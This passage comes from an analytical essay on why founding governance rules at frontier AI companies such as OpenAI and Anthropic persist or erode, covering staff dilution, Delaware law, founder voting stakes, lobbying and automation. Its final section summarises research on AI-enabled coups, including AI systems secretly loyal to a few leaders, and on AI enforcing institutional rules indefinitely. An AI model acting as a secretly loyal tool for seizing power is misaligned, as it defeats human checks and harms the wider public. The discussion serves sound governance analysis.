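When the market determines who is hired, the first ten employees make up a tenth of a 100-person company and have a tenth of their original influence on its composition. In the middle row, if a proportion a of newcomers resemble existing staff, the expected difference between the two companies, counted in red balls, grows by a factor of 1 + a/n each time a company of n people hires one more. If a is one half, the difference grows from six balls to about 19 by the time each company has 100 employees. Careful recruitment can therefore preserve much of the founders' influence, but a company that fills half its jobs this way still loses about two thirds of the original difference, measured as a share of staff.

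OpenAI's staff grew to several thousand within two years of the 2023 crisis, so most never worked under the board that dismissed Altman. Nobody has published evidence on how many employees care about the nonprofit, or whether recent recruits care less than early ones. People who apply to a company known for its mission may also be more committed to that mission than the average researcher. The urn's fixed share of one in five doesn't account for this.

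Hiring weakens employees' belief in a governance rule and their understanding of it, which matters when the rule's guardian needs them to obey. It does not dilute the legal right itself. Anthropic's Class T share elects the same number of directors whether the company employs 100 people or 100,000.

### Rules that few rivals copy

Mission guardians would benefit from coordination effects only if other companies adopted them too. The people best placed to copy OpenAI's guardians were those who left to start their own companies. Anthropic's founders adopted a modified version. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab did not, even though Sutskever had been one of OpenAI's guardians.

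Thinking Machines became a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's for-profit arm and, briefly, xAI did. More unusually, Murati could outvote all the other directors combined, according to press reports in 2025. AI founders have thus copied the legal form that burdens investors least, along with various ways of keeping control for themselves. Anthropic's Class F share is one of these ways of keeping control. Investors know founder control well from Meta and Google, and this familiarity favours founders over trustees.

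Fried and Reiter point out that a lone guardian also achieves less, because rivals without guardians will take on any profitable but dangerous project that its company gives up. This weakens persistence as well as safety, since employees have less reason to defend a rule that costs them money and only moves the work to a competitor.

An unfamiliar governance rule costs more to attack as well as more to keep. The standard proposals that worked against staggered boards are no use against Anthropic's trust. An investor who wants to remove the trust must study a unique set of documents, some of them unpublished, and can't reuse that work at other companies. For a company worth more than a trillion dollars, though, neither cost is likely to determine whether the rule lasts.

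### What the law allows

Corporate law could keep founding rules in place even when everyone with a vote wanted to drop them, but in the United States it mostly does not. Delaware, for example, requires only a majority vote to amend a charter, and it has loosened its rules for leaving public benefit status. When the state created that status in 2013, an existing company needed the approval of 90% of its stock to adopt it and two thirds to give it up. Since July 2020 an ordinary majority has been enough for either, unless the company's charter requires more. The change made the status more attractive to hesitant companies, but it also made their promise less binding.

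At Anthropic, the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote. If the charter sets no higher threshold, they could give shareholder approval on their own for ending the company's status as a public benefit corporation. But the board would have to propose the change first, and the founders choose only three of its seven members. They would need one of the four directors elected by the trust to agree.

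Even a veto attached to a class of shares may not survive a merger, because Delaware courts read special voting rights narrowly. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), the Court of Chancery held that preferred stockholders, who could vote as a class on charter amendments that harmed them, had no such vote on a merger with the same effect. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the state's Supreme Court reached the opposite result because Avatex's charter covered changes made "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". If a founder's lawyers leave out that phrase, a merger may be able to remove the founder's veto.

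A company can also move its legal home to another state. Since August 2022, holders of a majority of a Delaware corporation's stock have been able to convert it directly into a Nevada or Texas corporation. This previously required a unanimous vote, although companies could often get the same result through a merger. In February 2025, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled on Tripadvisor's plan to move to Nevada, whose law is more favorable to directors and controlling shareholders. The court held that the prospect of fewer future lawsuits did not by itself give the controller a special benefit that required close judicial review.

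SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company bar shareholders from suing directors on its behalf unless they hold a minimum stake, which the company can set as high as 3% of its stock. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion.

Delaware responded to such departures in March 2025 by making its law more favourable to controllers. A controlling shareholder can now protect most deals with the company from challenge by getting approval from either a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders. A buyout of the public shareholders still needs both approvals to be protected. Shareholders can also demand fewer kinds of company records. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*. The changes leave a mission guardian's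 veto intact, but they make it harder for ordinary shareholders to find out how a founding rule was dropped and to challenge a controller who gained from its removal.

The same permissive law also lets founders write rules that are very hard to remove. A charter can require 90% approval for an amendment or give a single share a veto. xAI lost its benefit status despite Nevada's stricter law. No leading AI company with mission guardians has used a majority vote to drop its benefit status or left Delaware to escape a founding rule.

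### How strong is the evidence?

This section ranks the six features only by the strength of the evidence, from strongest to weakest. A feature may matter a great deal even if there is little evidence about it so far.

1. **Need for capital.** OpenAI's investors set deadlines with sums attached, and OpenAI removed its profit caps in time for the largest payment. The same investors paid while the nonprofit kept control, so the evidence is much better for financial terms than for the right to choose directors.
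2. **Mobile staff with shares.** Employees reversed the most important decision that OpenAI's guardians ever made, and the hiring deal at Inflection shows that a buyer can take a company's people and leave its structure behind. How far money moved the employees is still unclear.
3. **Suppliers with shares.** Microsoft's part in the 2023 crisis is hard to separate from that of the staff. Later contracts give suppliers the means to put pressure on guardians, but there is no public case of their having done so.
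4. **Few imitators.** That most founders have chosen other structures is clear enough. That this has made any existing guardian easier to defeat is an inference.
5. **Speed and dilution.** The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on how companies choose recruits and on whether newcomers care less about founding rules, which nobody has measured at these companies.
6. **Permissive law.** The exits are real, but the one prominent AI company known to have abandoned its benefit status did so under one of the stricter statutes.

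## Which features of frontier AI firms strengthen persistence?

The growth that weakens some founding rules can also make control harder to take away. As a company sells shares to pay for computers, founders who keep their votes have less to gain from giving up control, as the earlier table of controllers' stakes showed. This protects whatever arrangement gives them the votes, even if it is only a month old. A structure may also last because public officials can enforce it, because the company helps write the laws that govern it, or, in future, because machines have replaced the employees who could have overturned it.

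### Most of the votes, few of the shares

By the formula derived earlier from Bebchuk and Roe, a controller who owns a fraction k of the shares and values control at B refuses any change that would raise the company's value by less than B(1 − k)/k. Suppose control of an AI company is worth 1% of the company's value to its controller. A controller with a 10% stake would block changes worth up to 9% of the company's value, and one with a 2% stake would block changes worth up to 49%.

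Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock. Each had between 237 million and 241 million shares after the listing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*), or about 1.67 billion in all. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares promised but not yet issued (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders own about 9% of that total and about 13% of the shares already issued.

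The founders could keep their votes with far less stock. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, a founder retains a say over the controlling share by keeping 2% of the Class A stock he or she held at the listing. That is about 4.8 million shares each, worth some $400 million at the offer price.

| Who has control | Share of the stock | Largest gain they would refuse, if control is worth 1% of the company |
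|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 | 26% | about 3% |
| Anthropic's founders, November 2026 | 9% | about 10% |
| Google's founders, 2025 | 6% | about 16% |
| Anthropic's founders after giving away 80% | 1.8% | about 53% |
| Anthropic's founders with the least they can keep | 0.18% | about 540% |

With the smallest of these stakes, Anthropic's founders would turn down an offer of six times what the company is worth.

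The calculation assumes that the founders would lose all the benefits of control and that nobody would pay them separately for the loss. Such a payment is possible, since Hubbell paid the holders of its high-vote shares. But when a buyer wants a whole company, American courts limit how much extra a controller can take for agreeing to the sale (Bebchuk and Kastiel 2019, *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*).

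The calculation also treats the seven founders as one person. They own nearly equal stakes, so if each also gets a seventh of the benefits of control, each has the same threshold as the group. If they value control differently, the outcome depends on whether four of the seven want to keep it.

The most important assumption is that a share is worth nothing to a founder once a charity owns it. But a founder who cares about malaria research would lose something by blocking a change that would have let a charity funding that research sell its Anthropic stock for 30% more. If the founders valued the charities' money as much as their own, their effective stake would remain 9% after the gifts, and they would still block only changes worth up to about 10%. If they valued it half as much, the limit would be about 17%.

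The pledged gifts may come slowly. Canelakes quotes Anthropic's filing, which describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders also cannot sell most of their stock for up to a year after the listing.

### What Bebchuk and Kastiel add

Bebchuk and Kastiel studied controllers who own less than 15% of a company. They write the largest loss to the company that a controller will accept as B/a, where B is the controller's private benefit from control and a is the controller's fraction of the shares. This is the same formula, measured from the company's market value, which excludes those private benefits. In their example, where control brings a benefit of $100 million, a controller with 25% of the stock will accept a loss to the company of up to $400 million for that benefit, and one with 5% will accept a loss of up to $2 billion.

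The largest loss that a controller will accept rises faster as the controller's stake gets smaller. A drop from 30% to 25% adds about $67 million to that loss, while a drop from 10% to 5% adds $1 billion. A founder's later sales of stock therefore change the founder's incentives much more than the first ones do.

How small a founder's stake can get before they lose their voting majority depends on how the charter assigns votes. The most common arrangement in Bebchuk and Kastiel's main sample, used by 43% of the companies, gives the controller's shares ten votes each, so a controller needs 9.1% of the stock to keep a majority. Anthropic's founders hold almost exactly that much. If their shares had ten votes and everyone else's had one, they would have about half the votes today, but only about 16% after giving away four fifths of their stock to meet their pledge. Their fixed 50.1% of the votes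 lets them keep the pledge without losing the majority.

Bebchuk and Kastiel call this technique hardwiring, and found that a quarter of the 122 controlled companies in their main sample hardwired either votes or board seats. Anthropic does both, since its founders have a fixed share of the vote and its trust has a fixed majority of the board. Ford's charter has given the Ford family 40% of the votes for decades, even as the family's stake fell from 12% in 1956 to 1.78% in early 2015. The family only had to keep the shares that carried this right to stay in charge over those sixty years, without having to persuade anyone.

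Some evidence suggests that controllers with small stakes keep control longer. Bebchuk and Kastiel cite Henrik Cronqvist and Mattias Nilsson, who found that companies controlled by families with a minority stake were about 50% less likely to be taken over than other companies. The families' refusal to sell may not explain the whole difference, because families may also choose to control companies that nobody else wants to buy.

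Bebchuk and Kastiel conclude that such control costs investors money, and most of the studies they review agree, but investors keep buying the shares. Lichtenberg reports Jay Ritter's figures on how technology companies' shares performed in the three years after listing, which go back to 1980. Companies with unequal votes did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks, and companies with one class of shares did 2.4 points worse. The unequal votes may not have caused the higher returns, since strong founders may be able to demand more votes. The cause hardly matters for persistence, because a founder who insists on control can still raise money as long as such listings do well.

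### When control is a means to a mission

Bebchuk and Kastiel define the "private benefits" of control broadly, to include both perks such as a corporate jet and the chance to move the world in a direction the controller favours. For the founders of an AI company, that chance may account for most of the value of control.

Before the listing, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that the company justified its unusual governance as a way to keep its safety commitments under stock market pressure. Founders who expect other owners to build AI less carefully would see losing control as a great loss, even if control brought them no personal gain. If B, the value they place on control, is 1% of Anthropic's value, it equals $15 billion, about a ninth of what their own shares were worth at the offer price. The founders have promised to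 give away 80% of those shares, so they might well give up a ninth of them to keep control. If B were 5% of the company's value, founders with their current stake would refuse to give up control even if doing so raised that value by as much as 49%.

An outsider cannot tell a founder who is protecting a mission from one who likes being in charge, since both turn down the same offers to buy the company. They would act differently only if circumstances changed, for example if they came to think that a buyer would be just as careful. The founder protecting the mission would then have less reason to refuse, while the one who likes being in charge would still refuse.

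The Anthropic filing describes the trustees who elect most of the company's board as financially disinterested, so k is zero for them. If they value their power at all, no rise in the share price would be large enough to make them give it up. If they do not value it, they neither gain nor lose by giving it up, and the formula cannot predict their choice. In both cases, the outcome depends on what the trustees believe. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the company, so a large enough rise in the share price could outweigh the value it places on its power, although charity law restricts what its directors may do with that power.

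### Control adopted late

This argument also applies to structures adopted long after a company goes public. Comcast, the American cable company, listed in 1972 with three votes for each of the Roberts family's shares, and raised that to seven in 1982 and fifteen in 1984. Its present structure dates from 2001, 29 years after listing, when it amended its articles to give the family a third of the vote however many shares the company issued. The family's stake had fallen from 45% in 1978 to less than 1% by 2019, when Bebchuk and Kastiel wrote, but the 2001 rule remained in force.

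Facebook tried something similar and failed. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg used his votes to approve a plan that would have let him sell two thirds of his shares, reducing his stake to about 4% of the company, while keeping a majority of the votes. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017. Zuckerberg's votes would normally have settled the matter, but they did not help once the dispute moved to court.

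Anthropic's founders acquired their majority before the listing, when the people who had to agree were mostly investors who wanted the listing to go ahead. Everyone who has bought stock since then knew the terms. A governance structure added after a company's founding is easiest to challenge while it is being added. If nobody stops it then, it can be as hard to remove as an original one, even if it was added five years later.

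### Promises that outsiders hold

A company must keep a promise to a public official even after its leaders and investors change their minds, whereas the people who control a company defend a rule only as long as it suits them. The official owns no shares, may not accept payment for releasing the company from the promise, and usually has a successor with the same powers. Hershey and OpenAI both had such officials, but Ben & Jerry's did not.

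An attorney general often does not need to win in court. OpenAI stood to lose up to $20 billion of SoftBank's money if its restructuring came too late, so the delay from a lawsuit could have been very expensive. The attorneys general could therefore ask for substantial concessions in return for not objecting. OpenAI's need for capital had endangered its profit caps, but in this case it gave the attorneys general more power to protect the nonprofit.

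Officials can also impose a structure on a founder who controls the shareholder vote. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 privacy order. To settle, the company paid $5 billion and set up an independent privacy committee on its board, whose members Zuckerberg could not dismiss on his own. Outside shareholders had tried for years to impose a comparable limit on him by voting, without success.

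These promises do end, usually because the enforcer agrees. After losing in the Supreme Court in 1948, American film studios signed court-approved agreements that stopped them from controlling both films and cinemas. A judge ended the agreements in 2020 at the request of the Justice Department, which had originally demanded them but now thought the industry had changed too much for them to be useful. Under *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), a company that wants to change a court-approved settlement over the other side's objection must show a significant change in facts or law.

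OpenAI's terms are easier to reopen than a court order, because its memorandum with California is an agreement that the two sides can change without persuading a judge. Having to deal with two states makes the terms slightly more durable. If each attorney general had a 30% chance of agreeing to drop a term, and they decided independently, the chance that both would agree would be 9%. But Jennings of Delaware and Bonta of California worked together in 2025, and their successors may do so too, in which case needing both to agree adds much less protection.

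Enforcers also protect only what they care about, as the removal of OpenAI's profit caps showed. A founder who wants a particular rule to last would need to make sure that some official has both the authority and a reason to enforce it. As far as the public documents show, no official has either in the case of Anthropic's trust.

### Who writes the rules?

Bebchuk and Roe's rule-driven path dependence works largely through lobbying, and AI companies and their leaders spend money on politics. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Leading the Future, an opposing political fund, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

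Most of this money is spent on debates over how to regulate AI and who should do it. In 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws, arguing that dozens of different rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Dario Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation because he thought it was too blunt when the technology was moving so fast. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

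The companies also disagreed over California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without such a law, competition would give developers a growing incentive to cut back their own safety and disclosure programmes. OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, so that companies would not have to satisfy several regulators.

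Anthropic's reason for supporting SB 53 concerns persistence. A company that doubts it can keep a voluntary promise under pressure may ask the state to hold it and its rivals to that promise. SB 53 offers only partial protection, since a developer can rewrite its safety plan as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. But this requirement makes it harder to abandon a plan silently, whereas xAI could give up its benefit status in 2024 without announcing it.

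None of these measures changes who elects a company's directors, so any protection they give existing structures is indirect. Rules that are expensive to follow may keep out new rivals, and a company with fewer rivals can more easily keep an unusual board. Overriding state AI laws would probably not change the role of OpenAI's nonprofit, because the attorneys general rely on charity law. The AI companies' campaigns are therefore weak evidence that rules help preserve existing governance structures.

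The better evidence is in corporate law, where controllers can leave a state whose rules they dislike. Delaware's 2025 law also narrowed the definition of a controlling shareholder. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) explains that the term now covers only those with at least a third of the votes or a right to appoint most of the board, so it misses founders whose influence far exceeds their votes. Anthropic's founders still count, and its trust probably does too. Sam Altman would not have counted in November 2023, because he returned to OpenAI through the support of its staff and Microsoft, not through any shares.

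The same article describes another recent provision, section 122(18) of the Delaware code, which lets a board hand important governance powers to a shareholder by contract. Founders with small stakes can use this to gain further control late in a company's life without amending the charter. A board could presumably also use it to give such powers to a mission guardian.

Some lawyers want the law to move the other way. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware’s Dual Class Dilemma* argues that when a controller with a small stake can remove directors, courts should examine even decisions with no obvious conflict of interest. If judges adopted this view, controlling a company through a small stake would carry more legal risk. For now, legislators in the states that compete for companies have mostly changed the law in controllers' favour, and each company that leaves a state gives its legislators another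 reason to do so.

### When a company needs fewer people

Employees have been the strongest check on formal power at any AI company so far. In 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as CEO, then reinstated him after most of the staff threatened to quit. Employees have this power only as long as the company needs them.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could help a small group seize political power. Even dictators have needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and enough of them could bring a ruler down by refusing. If AI systems could do this work, a small group would no longer need anyone's cooperation. They argue that the danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to a few leaders, openly or in secret, or if only a few people have access to the most capable ones. The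 same reasoning applies to control of a company.

If a company's 1,000 employees do all its work in equal shares and 900 walk out, output falls by 90%. If machines do three quarters of the work and can keep running without people, the same walkout cuts output by only about 23%. The directors might then wait out the revolt and hire replacements.

Who gains from automating a company's work depends on who controlled the company beforehand. If OpenAI could have run without most of its staff in 2023, the nonprofit's directors would probably have been able to enforce their legal right to remove the chief executive, and automation would have preserved the founding structure. But a board relies on others to carry out its orders. If the chief executive decides whose instructions the company's AI systems follow, the directors' decision may have no effect. A company that automates its work would therefore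 have to settle whose instructions its systems follow in a dispute, and that choice could matter more than most of the charter.

William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another Forethought paper, argues that advanced AI could enforce an institution's rules indefinitely. Human institutions change partly because each generation interprets the old rules in its own way. An AI system could keep the original interpretation, and people could store copies of the system and consult them centuries later. At the drone company, such a system might have decided in the first week that a software update counts as a new model, and applied that ruling ever since. This would prevent both drift and conversion, but it would also preserve a founder's mistakes.

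MacAskill's argument holds only if nobody can replace or retrain the system that enforces the rules. At a company, the people who control its computers normally can. The system would then protect the rules no better than a loyal staff would, and only for as long as those people wanted it to.

How close companies are to this is uncertain. By Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. This implies that it has not fully succeeded yet. In RE-Bench, a 2024 test by the research group METR, AI agents outscored human experts at research engineering when both had two hours, but lost to them when both had 32. Models have since become far better at long tasks. Employees' leverage depends on whether a company can keep going for months after most of them have left, which no AI company has tried.

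A walkout could still stop nearly all the work at a company where AI does three quarters of it, if the AI's share depends on tasks that people still do, such as choosing projects, checking results and fixing what breaks. Each person who left would then halt four times as much work as before. Automation could therefore make a few employees more powerful for years before it made them dispensable. However, a chief executive might also find it easier to choose those few and keep them loyal than to do the same with a staff of thousands.

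This could affect Anthropic's employees sooner than others because, on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders need employees' votes to overrule the trust. If the company came to need far fewer people, management would in effect choose most of the voters, and the trustees would lose whatever protection a large, independent-minded staff gives them.

A company without employees would still need chips, electricity, customers and a government willing to let it operate. In a dispute over who was in charge, a cloud provider would have to decide which side's orders to accept, and a judge could tell it which. Whoever controlled the company would still face a check after employees lost their leverage, but it would come from a few suppliers and officials who mostly don't know what the company is doing, rather than from several thousand people who work there and do.
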